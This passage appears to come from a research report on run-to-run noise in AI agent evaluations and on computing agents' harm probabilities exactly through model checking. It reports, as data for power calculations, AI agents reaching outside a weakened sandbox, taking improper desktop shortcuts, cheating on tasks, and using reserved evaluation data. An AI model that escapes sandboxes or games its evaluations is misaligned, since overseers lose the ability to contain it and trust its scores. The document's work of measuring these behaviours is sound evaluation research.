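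Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size, the hardware and the division of work between chips can all change the order in which numbers are added. The resulting rounding errors are tiny, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, an error can change which one is chosen. Every later token depends on the text so far, so a single changed token can change the rest of the episode.

In the KTH experiment, pairs of episodes on the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0 only delayed the split, moving the median position of the first different token from 5 to 56 for DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent and from 9 to 32 for Qwen3-32B.

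One pair of episodes shows how a divergence in the generated text can change the outcome. Qwen3-32B, run at temperature 0, had to add a method to a class in the web framework Django. The two episodes were identical for 93 tokens, until one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first episode, the agent searched a single file and later inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task. The texts diverged before the agent used a tool in either episode, so the environment could not have caused the divergence.

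Most splits are probably less dramatic, and two episodes can differ from the fifth token onward and still end with the same fix. The spread of the scores is better evidence that the noise persists, since it was no smaller at temperature 0 for any of the six agents.

The environment adds randomness later in the episode. Yang, Yang and Liu (2026), in *WatchPoint*, found in the logs of web-development agents that test servers sometimes started too slowly, commands sometimes hit a 60-second limit, and the computer sometimes listed files in a different order. They attribute their run-to-run variation to such events rather than to the model. But they used models hosted by other companies and did not measure the effect of rounding separately, so the logs do not show how much of the variation came from each.

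Temperature 0 can also change the agent that the evaluator is trying to measure. DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points in nano-agent and 15 in R2E-Gym, while Devstral-2 was unaffected in both.

### Repeated runs on other benchmarks

*WatchPoint* provides a second measurement of the noise. The system inspects a web application after a coding agent fails a task, then gives the agent feedback for a second attempt. Because the feedback comes only after a failure, Yang and colleagues treat differences between first attempts made with and without the system as noise. With the model MiniMax M2.7 at temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail. With GLM-5, 104 of 820 (12.7%) did.

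A task with success probability pᵢ flips, meaning that two independent runs give different results, with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). A flip rate of 11.5% therefore implies an average within-task variance of 0.0575, which is about 40% of the total variance for an agent with MiniMax's score of roughly 17%. The share for GLM-5 is about 35%. Both shares are close to the 50% found on SWE-bench Verified, although the flip rates look low compared with the roughly 22% implied by DeepSWE-preview's variance.

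However, feedback can also affect the comparison between first attempts. The benchmark, Web-Bench, arranges its tasks in chains of twenty and ends a chain when the agent fails the same task twice. If feedback helps the agent solve the third task on its second try, the agent gets a first attempt at the fourth. The projects for which the researchers had switched feedback off don't have this problem, but their results also varied. On five such projects, the share of tasks solved within two attempts was 38% in one run and 17% in the other.

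The chains amplify the noise because one early failure counts as a failure on every later task. Yang and colleagues conclude that overall differences of up to 6 points could arise by chance. The feedback raised MiniMax's overall score by 1.5 points, well within that range. A fairer measure is the share of retried tasks that the agent solved, which was 57.6% (38 of 66) with feedback and 45.1% without it. If a similar number of tasks were retried without feedback, this gap would be about 1.4 standard errors, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

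*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) reports noise concentrated in particular tasks. Its benchmark combines 16 programming scenarios with two types of simulated user, making 32 test points. Over five runs, an agent based on GLM-5.1 passed the automatic checks every time on 15 points, failed every time on one, and had mixed results on the other 16. Within-task variance makes up about 64% of the total variance in these pass-or-fail results, a higher share than on SWE-bench Verified, perhaps because the researchers deliberately chose a model of middling ability.

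The benchmark's main score, which averages the pass rate with five grades from a judge model, looks much steadier. Its standard deviation over the five runs was only 0.94 on a scale of 100, and the automatic checks accounted for 60.5% of that variance. Based on the individual results, the pass rate alone should have a standard deviation of about 6 points, because it rests on only 32 episodes. Most agents on the leaderboard have a single run, so a gap such as 64.8 against 64.1 between two DeepSeek models is weak evidence that one is better. But GLM-5.1 scored 67.3 when Podivilov and colleagues ran it on their own computers and 60.6 when they ran it through an outside provider. That drop is too large to be ordinary run-to-run noise, so the company serving a model can matter as much as the choice between neighbouring models.

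Differences between agents are hardest to distinguish from noise when nearly every episode fails. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 106 long office tasks across business applications, most requiring more than 100 steps. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 each completed four tasks in full (3.8%), while four other models, including the newer GPT-5.5, each completed two (1.9%). Even the gap between four tasks and none is not significant, since an exact test gives a p-value of at least 0.125.

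The benchmark also awards partial credit for intermediate results, and the models' partial-credit scores range from about 23% to 44%. When Shi and colleagues tested four models repeatedly, taking the best of three attempts raised the partial-credit score by roughly 8 points. The top three models scored 43.9%, 43.8% and 43.2%, so their order is probably arbitrary.

### Fifty-two runs on one task

A team that wants an agent for its own work may care about one type of task rather than a benchmark's average. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied this case in depth in *Identical Runs, Different Results*. Their agents had to improve a working program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. The researchers scored each finished program on a million flights the agents had never seen. The score, called AUC, is the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a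 randomly chosen punctual one.

Six combinations of scaffold and model each ran 52 times. Scores within a combination typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. Scoring noise was about 0.0005, and retraining a finished program changed its score by about 0.0002, so nearly all the variation came from differences in what the agents did.

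Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also calculated what would happen if a team compared two scaffolds on the same model using three runs each. The scaffold with the lower average would come out ahead 28% to 44% of the time, compared with 50% if the team chose by coin toss. Detecting the largest differences they observed between scaffolds would take about 39 runs of each scaffold on one model and 113 on another. They chose these differences after seeing the data, so the true differences may be smaller and take even more runs to detect.

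A change of model was easier to detect. Moving from GLM-5.3 Flash to the larger GLM-5.3 raised the average by 0.0091, which was 7.1 standard errors from zero after about 150 runs of each. But the difference was smaller than the noise in one run, so a team that ran each model once would pick the worse one 28% of the time.

In the three-run comparison, keeping the best of three valid programs raised the typical final score by 0.0081, almost as much as changing the model did. Three attempts are often enough to find a good program, but too few to rank the agents.

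### Testing published safety differences

Safety results are usually proportions too, so the same methods apply. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which has stronger safeguards against misuse. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) covers a test in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the agent from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

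The significance of these differences depends on the number of scenarios, which the percentages alone do not reveal. But the power formula shows how many scenarios each comparison would need. To distinguish 3.1% from 3.3%, the calculation is

n = 7.85 × (0.031 × 0.969 + 0.033 × 0.967)/0.002² ≈ 120,000

independent scenarios per model. For 3.3% and 39%, the formula gives 17, and an exact test needs about 20. Any test large enough to produce a figure like 3.1% would almost certainly separate the last two.

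*Section 4a*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says that Anthropic's broadest behavioural audit of that model had 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios. If a sandbox test had 2,300 independent scenarios per model, the smallest difference it could reliably detect near a rate of 3% would be about 1.5 percentage points, seven times the gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5. The test is best read as finding no difference between those two models, though it doesn't show that their rates are equal.

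The same summary reports that, when operating a graphical desktop under a prompt that discouraged improper shortcuts, or "hacking", models still took them at rates of 3.8% for Mythos Preview, 20.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how many independent tests of each model would give an 80% chance of detecting differences of these sizes. It also includes a comparison from the flight-delay study, in which 6 of 156 runs with GLM-5.3 Flash broke the data rules or produced an unusable program, compared with 12 of 156 with GLM-5.3.

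| Behaviour | Models | Rates | Tests needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching outside the sandbox | Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 3.1%, 3.3% | about 120,000 |
| Rule-breaking or unusable result | GLM-5.3 Flash and GLM-5.3 | 3.8%, 7.7% | about 570 |
| Desktop hacking | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | 20.6%, 31.6% | about 250 |
| Desktop hacking | Mythos Preview and Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8%, 20.6% | about 60 |
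| Desktop hacking | Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 | 3.8%, 31.6% | about 30 |
| Reaching outside the sandbox | Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5 | 3.3%, 39% | about 20 |

The GLM comparison had 156 runs per model, about a quarter of the number needed. The larger model failed twice as often as the smaller one, but Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka report a p-value of 0.22 and rightly decline to call it less reliable.

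Their counts of rule-breaking alone are weak evidence that the combinations broke the rules at different rates, and not enough to rank them. In each of the six combinations with 52 runs, between zero and five runs trained on data reserved for evaluation or used information from the batch of flights they were supposed to predict. Comparing five violations with none gives a p-value of 0.057, even before correcting for the choice of the two most extreme combinations. A joint test of all six gives about 0.04.

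Rare violations can still have a large effect on a ranking. Only ten of those 312 runs broke the rules, but they included the seven highest scores. The researchers also cite an evaluation of OpenAI's o3 by METR, an organisation that tests advanced models. METR found cheating in 7 of 164 attempts and said that counting those attempts as successes would have put o3's score well above that of human experts. The 95% Wilson interval for the cheating rate is 2.1% to 8.5%, a fourfold range.

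For rare events, the number of violations matters more than the number of episodes. If the worse agent has a low violation rate and the better agent's rate is lower by a proportion r, the power formula simplifies to

violations expected from the worse agent ≈ 7.85 × (2 − r)/r²

Detecting a halving of the violation rate takes about 47 expected violations from the worse agent, whether they occur in 500 episodes or 500,000. Detecting a 10% reduction takes about 1,500, and a 90% reduction about 11. OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks found a halving between Sol and GPT-6 Astra. If the tasks were independent, flag counts of 24 and 12 would be enough to make that difference significant. A simulation of this size can probably support a claim of a halving even when fewer than one task in a thousand produces a flag.

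### Which differences survive

On a benchmark of about 500 tasks, a lead of 1 or 2 points from single runs is weak evidence that one agent is better, even on those tasks. Leads of 3 or 4 points are borderline and need repeated runs. A lead of 5 points is usually enough to conclude that one agent is better on those tasks, and a lead of 10 points or more is enough under almost any reasonable calculation. Smaller benchmarks need larger leads. For safety rates, a drop from tens of percent to a few percent is convincing after several dozen independent tests, but evaluators don't normally run enough tests to establish a difference of a few tenths of a point between two rates near 3%.

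Progress between generations of models is far larger than this noise. Examples include the fall from 39% to about 3% in the sandbox test and the rise of tens of points within a year or two on many benchmarks. The repeat-run studies don't suggest that gains of this size are due to chance, but they do cast doubt on the order of models with similar scores and on small improvements from a new prompt, tool or scaffold.

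A difference that is unlikely to be noise may not hold under other conditions. At the recommended temperatures, DeepSWE-preview beat Qwen3-32B, the model it was built from, by 15 points in nano-agent and 10.5 in R2E-Gym. At temperature 0 in R2E-Gym, Qwen3-32B was ahead by 3.1 points. With ten runs for each model, that lead is about four standard errors from zero, so neither result is likely to be due to chance. Changing only the scaffold moved Devstral-2's score by nearly 29 points. In the flight-delay study, the larger model's advantage fell from 0.87 to 0.44 run-to-run standard deviations when the researchers scored the same programs on flights from the following year.

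No survey seems to have established what fraction of reported differences between agents is noise. The repeat-run studies cover a handful of benchmarks and mostly open-weight models, and none sampled published comparisons at random. The fraction would also depend heavily on which comparisons were counted, since neighbours on a leaderboard are indistinguishable much more often than models a generation apart. Published gains are probably noisier than a random sample of comparisons would be, because developers are more likely to announce a change when its test run happened to go well.

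## Exact evaluation by dynamic programming

An evaluator who knows the probability of every action and every response doesn't need repeated runs. The table for the file-deletion example gives both agents' values with a standard error of zero. That table has only four paths, but in most environments the number of paths grows too fast to list them all. Dynamic programming avoids listing them by calculating each state's value once and reusing it for every path that passes through that state.

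### From a policy to a Markov chain

A Markov decision process leaves the choice of action open. Once the evaluator fixes a policy, each state has a single probability distribution over next states:

P_π(s′ | s) = Σ_a π(a | s) T(s′ | s, a)

The sum runs over all actions, and T is the environment's transition probability. The result is a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call it the chain induced by the policy.

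In the file-deletion example, agent A's chain moves from the start to "checked" with probability 0.90, directly to "deleted safely" with probability 0.08, and directly to "only copy destroyed" with probability 0.02.

### Backward induction

For an agent that takes at most H actions, let V_t(s) be the expected reward from step t onwards when the agent is in state s. After the last action there is nothing left to earn, so V_H(s) = 0 in every state. Each earlier value follows from the later ones:

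V_t(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) [r(s, a) + Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V_(t+1)(s′)]

The outer sum averages over the agent's actions, and the inner sum averages over the environment's responses. The evaluator computes values backward from the last step to step 0, which gives the value of the starting state.

The probability of harm can be computed by setting the reward to 1 when the episode first enters an unsafe state and to 0 at every other step. The total reward is then 1 if the episode contains a harm and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability of harm. Here r(s, a) is the probability that action a leads from a safe state s to an unsafe one, which is 0.2 for deleting the folder immediately.

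The example now takes two prompts per agent, one before the check and one after it. No harm can follow a check, so the harm value of "checked" is 0, and the values at the start are

agent A: 0.90 × 0 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02

agent B: 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01

If success is rewarded instead, "checked" has a value of 0.9 and the starting state has a value of 0.89 for A and 0.895 for B. Sampling would need about 2,300 episodes per agent to distinguish the two on harm and about 60,000 per agent on success. The calculation makes both comparisons with four prompts, provided each prompt returns the agent's action probabilities and not just one action.

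The reward has to stop after the first harm. If every harm earned a reward, the formula would give the expected number of harms rather than the probability of at least one. Over 100 requests, agent A destroys two folders on average, but its probability of destroying at least one is 87%. A discount factor would also distort the result. With a factor of 0.95 per step, a harm on the twentieth step would count as only 0.38 of a harm.

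### Harm without a time limit

Some evaluators want the probability that an agent ever reaches an unsafe state, however long it runs. There is no last step from which to work backwards, so they solve a set of equations instead. Let x(s) be the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state from s. Then x(s) = 1 in unsafe states, x(s) = 0 in states from which no unsafe state is reachable, and everywhere else

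x(s) = Σ_s′ P_π(s′ | s) x(s′)

There is one linear equation for each unknown, and *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) restates the standard theorem that the solution is unique.

Suppose that a third agent lists the folder's contents again half of the time, checks for a backup 45% of the time and deletes immediately 5% of the time, and that it behaves the same way after every listing. Its probability of eventually destroying the only copy satisfies

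x = 0.50x + 0.45 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.2

which gives x = 0.02. With a limit of two actions, backward induction gives 0.015.

The evaluator has to set the value of states that can't lead to success to zero before solving. If "gave up" is a state that leads only back to itself, its equation is x = x, which every number satisfies. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (2025) describes a system with infinitely many solutions for this reason. Adding the step number to the state removes the problem, because the chain then has no loops.

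A probability without a time limit can also be useless for comparison. *SafetyDrift* (2026) models an agent's behaviour as a chain of five states in which risk never falls. The probability of eventually reaching a violation is 1 from every other state, but the probability of reaching one within five steps is 46.3% from the state labelled "mild" and 29.5% from the one labelled "critical".

### What the calculation requires

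Exact evaluation requires a list of states, known transition probabilities, and the agent's action probabilities. The action probabilities sometimes come directly from the model's token probabilities and otherwise have to be estimated. Each state also has to contain everything the agent bases its choice on.

Small errors in the transition probabilities can change the result substantially. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for a program that performs these calculations, analyses a children's game in which players throw a die and try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. With a fair die, the best strategy wins with probability 0.63. If the probability of each face can be anywhere from 5/36 to 7/36, instead of exactly 6/36, the best strategy's winning probability ranges from 0.43 to 0.80. The calculation does not detect such errors.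 If the only copy is at stake in 25% of folders rather than the assumed 20%, agent A's true harm probability is 2.5%, but the evaluator will still get exactly 2%.

Both *SafetyDrift* and *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fit their chains to recorded agent runs. The arithmetic is exact, but its inputs are sample averages, so the result still has a standard error.

Following only the most likely action in each state simplifies the calculation but can give the wrong probability. Gross and Spieker tested this shortcut on small neural networks trained to play simplified video games. In Crazy Climber, where the player climbs a wall and avoids falling objects, it gave a collision probability of 0, while the policy's true probability was 1. The query had no time limit, so even a small chance of a bad move at each step would eventually lead to a collision. In two other games, the shortcut was correct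 to two decimal places. In the file-deletion example, it would wrongly give both agents a harm probability of 0, because checking is the most likely first action for each.

Following every possible action in Crazy Climber raised the number of reachable states from 8,192 to 40,960 and the running time from about 2.5 minutes to 22 minutes. Language models give nearly every action some probability, so an exact calculation for a language model may have to cover most of the environment.

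### The cost of memory

Suppose an environment has 1,000 states and ten actions, and episodes last 20 steps. If the agent's choice depends only on the current state, the evaluator needs 1,000 queries to learn the whole policy. Backward induction then takes at most 20 × 1,000 × 10 × 1,000 = 200 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in about a second.

If the agent reads its whole transcript, the evaluator has to treat each history as a separate state. Ten possible actions at each of 20 steps produce 10²⁰ complete histories, even when every action has only one possible result. The agent chooses an action at about 10¹⁹ partial histories, and querying it at all of them would take about 350,000 years at a million queries per second. Sampling a thousand 20-step episodes takes only 20,000 queries, and neither the number of queries nor the standard error depends on how many histories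 are possible.

In intermediate cases, an agent that sees the current state and its own last action has 10,000 situations to cover, and one that sees the state and the step number has 20,000. Volk and colleagues note that model checkers usually represent a policy with memory as a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of internal settings. The number of combined states is then at most the number of environment states times the number of settings. In the file-deletion example, two settings are enough to record whether the agent has checked.

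The environment alone can also have too many states for exact evaluation. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) points out that the computation dynamic programming requires is polynomial in the number of states, but that the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of variables describing them. For example, ten yes-or-no facts about a computer give 1,024 states, and 30 give more than a billion.

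Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, measured how much of the history matters in the telecom customer-service tasks of tau2-bench. They replayed 1,721 conversations and reduced each turn to a few facts, such as the kind of problem and the next check to make. Only 69 combinations of these facts occurred, and the last new one appeared in conversation 1,542. The full record of which checks the agent had made took 2,664 values, with new ones still appearing at the end, and the agents wrote 18,254 distinct messages.

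A program that acted on such facts, without any language model, solved 79% of one set of tasks. But states that contain enough to choose good actions may not contain enough to predict what a particular agent will do. A language model reads the customer's words, and two conversations with the same facts can lead it to different actions. An evaluation based on the 69 combinations would therefore be exact only for an agent that saw nothing else.

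### Checking language models with Storm

Computer scientists call these methods probabilistic model checking and have long used them to analyse communication protocols and hardware. The user describes the system and writes a property in a formal language, usually probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). In PCTL, P(F water) is the probability of eventually falling into the water, where F stands for "finally". A program called a model checker builds the chain and solves the equations.

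Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, presented the first tool that does this for a language model's decisions in a fully specified environment. It works as follows:

1. A state encoder turns the current state into a prompt. In Frozen Lake, a 4 × 4 grid of ice with four holes, the prompt explains the map and the rules, gives the agent's position and requests a single word: LEFT, RIGHT, UP or DOWN.
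2. The language model answers. The random seed is fixed, so the same prompt always produces the same answer.
3. An action parser looks for a valid action in the answer. If there is none, it substitutes a default action or raises an error.
4. The tool adds every state to which this action can lead, then repeats the first three steps for each new state until no more appear. States that the agent cannot reach cost no queries.
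5. The model checker Storm computes the probability of the property on the finished chain.

The agent has no memory because each prompt contains only the current state. Its policy is π(s) = parser(model(encoder(s))).

In three environments, Gross and colleagues compared five small open-weight models with policies trained by reinforcement learning. In Frozen Lake, the agent moves in the chosen direction a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side. In the taxi environment it must not run out of fuel, and in the stock market environment it must not go bankrupt. The table gives the computed probability of the bad outcome, with the number of reachable states in parentheses.

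| Policy | Falls in the water | Runs out of fuel | Goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0.98 (17) | 0 (6) | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 (17) | 1 (11) | 0.15 (691) |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.96 (17) | 1 (11) | 0 (48) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.96 (17) | 0 (11) | 0 (94) |
| Mistral 7B | 0 (4) | 1 (11) | 0 (48) |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.18 (14) | 0 (252) | 0 (130) |

Four of the five language models almost always fell into the water, while the trained policy fell in with probability 0.18. The comparison favours the trained policy because it had learned by trial and error in the same environment. The language models had only a short description, and the researchers did not try to find the best prompt.

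Generating the language models' answers took nearly all the computing time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took more than four hours to cover the 17 states of Frozen Lake, while Gemma 3n took three seconds.

### Zero harm without success

Mistral could not have reached the goal in Frozen Lake, although its probability of 0 looks like the best result in the table. Its chain had only four reachable states, and the goal is six moves from the start, so every route to it passes through at least seven cells. On this map, the only way to stay within four cells and avoid the holes is to answer UP every time. The agent then bumps against the top edge and slips left and right along the first row forever.

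Evaluations should therefore report the success probability alongside the harm probability. An agent cannot both reach the goal and fall into the water, so a harm probability of 0.96 limits success to 4%, while a harm probability of 0 is compatible with any success rate. The zeros in the stock market are just as ambiguous, since an agent that always holds its position can never go bankrupt. Computing the success probability takes little extra computation, because the evaluator has already built the chain and doesn't need to query the model again.

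PCTL can also combine harm and success in one property. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) uses the "until" operator, U, to express the probability that a robot avoids collisions until it reaches its goal. A robot that never moves scores 0 on this property. But a single combined number can hide a difference in harm. In the file-deletion example, every success is also free of harm, so the combined number equals the success rate, which is nearly the same for both agents. Reporting harm and success separately is better.

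### What "exact" covers

The probabilities that Gross and colleagues computed are exact for one wording of the prompt, one parser and one random seed. Changing any of these creates a new policy with its own value.

The wording of the prompt may matter more than the differences between the models. Detecting the gap between 0.96 and 0.97 in Frozen Lake by sampling would take about 5,300 episodes per model, whereas the exact method needed at most 17 prompts. But another wording could easily reverse such a small gap. Exact evaluation makes this easy to test, since 100 wordings would take at most 1,700 prompts per model and the results would have no noise from sampling episodes.

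Some of the evaluated actions can come from the parser instead of the model. In the taxi environment, DeepSeek-R1 gave two invalid answers across six reachable states. If the parser replaced either answer with a default action, the score of 0 depended partly on that default.

Fixing the seed replaces the model's action probabilities with one random draw in each state. With about 90% of seeds, agent A would check, and the computed harm probability would be 0. With the other 10%, it would delete immediately, and the computed harm probability would be 0.2. No single seed gives the correct value of 0.02, which is the average over seeds.

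When an agent can return to a state, even the average over seeds can be wrong. With half of all seeds, the agent that lists the folder again half of the time would repeat the listing forever and never do harm, so averaging over seeds gives a harm probability of 0.01, half the true value. Gross and colleagues fixed the seed because Ollama, which they used to run the models, did not provide token probabilities. With those probabilities, the method Gross and Spieker had used for random policies might also work for language models.

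Numerical error is usually the smallest concern. Storm's default precision is one in a million. When Volk and colleagues loosened it to 0.1, the winning probability in the board game came out as 0.58 instead of 0.63.

But value iteration, the most common algorithm for problems without a time limit, can stop too early. It starts from 0, applies the equations repeatedly and stops when the numbers barely change. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, warn that the result can be arbitrarily far from the true probability. Suppose an agent does harm with probability 0.0000001 at each step and otherwise stays in the same state. It will eventually do harm with probability 1, but the first round of value iteration raises the estimate from 0 to only 0.0000001, so a program that stops when the change is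 below 0.000001 stops there.

Interval iteration avoids this by calculating a lower and an upper bound and stopping only when they are close together. Kohlen and colleagues wrote a version with a computer-checked proof of correctness that covers rounding errors, and it was about as fast as existing tools. Backward induction with a fixed horizon doesn't have this stopping problem because it always ends after H rounds.

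### Newer applications

The five models in the 2025 experiment had about one to seven billion parameters and were far weaker than current agents, so their scores are mainly useful for demonstrating the method. Few researchers have applied it to language agents since. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of specification and verification methods, found no study in its collection that used this kind of model checking on an agent's plans.

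Vatsa and Eiers computed exact scores for much stronger models in a simulated coding task with 46 reachable states and known probabilities. Claude Opus 5.5, which chose a move in each state with a quick judgment, had an expected cost of 32.96 minutes per task, compared with 32.21 for the older Claude Opus 5, which reasoned before choosing. Dynamic programming over the same states found a policy with an expected cost of 29.94 minutes. These figures have no episode noise, but the models' answers are still random draws, and Claude also wrote the simulated world and its probabilities.

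In Gross's 2026 study, the language model writes a policy instead of acting, which avoids slow queries. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro wrote the weights of small neural networks, and the model checker Storm checked the networks. In three environments, all 18 runs produced a policy with the best achievable probability. A further experiment required the policy to keep a reserve of fuel. In one run, corrections based on a set of optimal actions raised the network's agreement with those actions to 98.4% but broke the fuel requirement. A policy can match nearly all the optimal actions and still fail if one of its errors is in a critical state. After the language model received Storm's result, it repaired the network in one round.

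*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) applies the same mathematics to text generation. Its chain describes the model's token-by-token output for a given input, and the model checker PRISM computes the probability of a property by backward induction. The chain leaves out unlikely continuations, and a theorem bounds the resulting error. This approach keeps the model's randomness instead of fixing a seed, but it requires access to the token probabilities.

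## Obtaining a language model's action probabilities

Exact evaluation needs π(a | h), the probability that the agent takes action a after history h. A language model gives probabilities for tokens, and an action may be many tokens long. Converting token probabilities to action probabilities is simple arithmetic if the model answers briefly and its token probabilities are available. If the model reasons first, or if the interface returns only text, the evaluator has to estimate the action probabilities by sampling. The evaluator can still calculate the environment's part of the evaluation exactly, which often removes the need for most of the episodes.

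### From tokens to actions

At each point in a text, the model gives every token i a score wᵢ, called a logit. The program that runs the model converts these scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(wᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature. If every action is a single token, such as CHECK or DELETE, these are already the action probabilities.

The probability of a longer string u is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated with the preceding tokens in place:

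π(u | h) = P(u₁ | h) × P(u₂ | h, u₁) × …

The last factor has to be the probability of the token that ends the answer. Without it, the probability computed for "delete" would include every longer answer that begins with that word. The first token alone can be uninformative. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* that "move left" and "move right" start with the same token.

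Some programs adjust these products for length so that long actions don't score too low, but the results are no longer the model's probabilities. *CollabFlow* (2026), a paper on teams of agents, gives the example of two actions of two tokens each, both with probability 1/2. Averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them turns each 1/2 into 0.71, so the two results add up to 1.41 instead of 1. *VIPER* (2025), an agent that works from descriptions of images, divides each product by the action's length. The resulting scores can be used to choose from a fixed list, but they are not the probabilities that the model would write each action by itself.

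Several strings can also lead to the same action. *CausalPlan* (2025), a planning method for cooperating agents, merges three spellings of "put onion in pot" that differ only in punctuation and capital letters, and adds their probabilities. If G(a | h, u) is the probability that the scaffold's parser turns text u into action a, the probability of the executed action is

π(a | h) = Σ_u π(u | h) G(a | h, u)

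The sum runs over every text the model could write. Most parsers are deterministic, so G is 0 or 1.

The parser also determines what happens when the model's output is not a valid action. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) describes a planning system for agents that see only part of their environment. Its parser accepts only a line in a fixed format. After any other answer, the system queries the model once more at temperature 0, and if that fails too, it executes a default action. In Gross's study of policies written as network weights, the program replaces an unavailable action with the first available one in alphabetical order.

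Such defaults can change a harm probability. Suppose that agent A's model writes CHECK with probability 0.86, DELETE with probability 0.10 and something unusable with probability 0.04. If the parser defaults to checking, agent A deletes with probability 0.10 and causes harm with probability 2%, as in the file-deletion example. If the parser defaults to deleting, the same model gives a deletion probability of 0.14 and a harm probability of 2.8%.

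### Sampling settings and format rules

Most agents don't draw tokens from the model's full distribution. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods set the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and scale up those of the kept tokens so that they sum to 1. For the Qwen3 models, Gu and colleagues used the recommended settings of temperature 0.6, top-k 20 and top-p 0.95.

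These settings can remove a rare action. Suppose a model gives CHECK a probability of 90% and DELETE 10% at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 raises the odds of CHECK from 9:1 to about 39:1, so the probability of DELETE falls to 2.5%. If the program then applies top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95, CHECK alone exceeds the threshold and DELETE is removed. The agent's harm probability is then 0, but an evaluator who used the unadjusted probabilities would report 2%.

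Rules that force a valid format also affect the policy. Many scaffolds block any token that would make the answer invalid. *CollabFlow* shows why this differs from discarding invalid answers and trying again. Suppose the only valid answers are "aa" and "ba". The model starts with "a" 90% of the time and "b" 10% of the time. The next token is "a" 10% of the time after "a" and 90% of the time after "b". Each valid answer therefore has probability 0.09, so an agent that retries until the answer is valid chooses each half of the time. An agent that blocks invalid tokens chooses "aa" 90% of the time, because blocking invalid second tokens doesn't change how often it starts with "a".

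The gap can be much larger over a whole episode. *Stateful CARS* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) compared the two approaches in a small customer-service workflow where few episodes satisfied all the rules. It measured the gap by total variation distance, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Blocking invalid actions step by step produced distributions between 0.36 and 0.97 away from the model's own distribution over valid episodes. An evaluator should therefore copy the deployed agent's decoding procedure exactly, including its retries.

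### Models that reason before they act

Many current agents write a reasoning text z before choosing an action. The action probability is then an average over everything the model might have thought:

π(a | h) = Σ_z π(z | h) π(a | h, z)

This sum has too many terms to add up. Even with only two plausible tokens at each position, there would be about 10³⁰ texts of 100 tokens.

The token probabilities after one reasoning text don't reliably give the agent's overall action probabilities because, as Gu and colleagues note, the text may already determine the answer. If 90% of agent A's reasoning texts end with a plan to check for a backup, the probability of checking will be almost 1 after most of them and almost 0 after the others. The evaluator can average these probabilities over many independent texts to get an unbiased estimate that is at least as precise as counting the chosen actions, but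 the gain in precision is negligible when nearly every text determines the action.

Turning off a model's reasoning makes its action probabilities readable but changes the agent. When Gu and colleagues asked models for random numbers, Qwen3 was more biased without reasoning than with it, and its only answer for a number between 1 and 100 was 42. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) instead has the model answer first and explain afterwards. The probabilities are then exact, but only for an agent that actually answers before it explains.

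Asking the model for its probabilities is no substitute either. Gu and colleagues told models to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, and repeated the prompt in 1,024 independent calls. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose server C in 70% of calls, B in 30%, and A or D about three times in total. An attacker who knew this could attack server D and escape inspection 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% against a guard that chose uniformly at random.

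### When the interface returns only text

Access to token probabilities varies. Flint and colleagues extracted them for GPT-4o through OpenAI's interface, but the program Gross and colleagues used to run open models did not provide them. Many commercial interfaces return only text, or probabilities for only a few likely tokens. If the model's reasoning is hidden, even a full list of token probabilities for the visible answer would depend on text the evaluator can't see.

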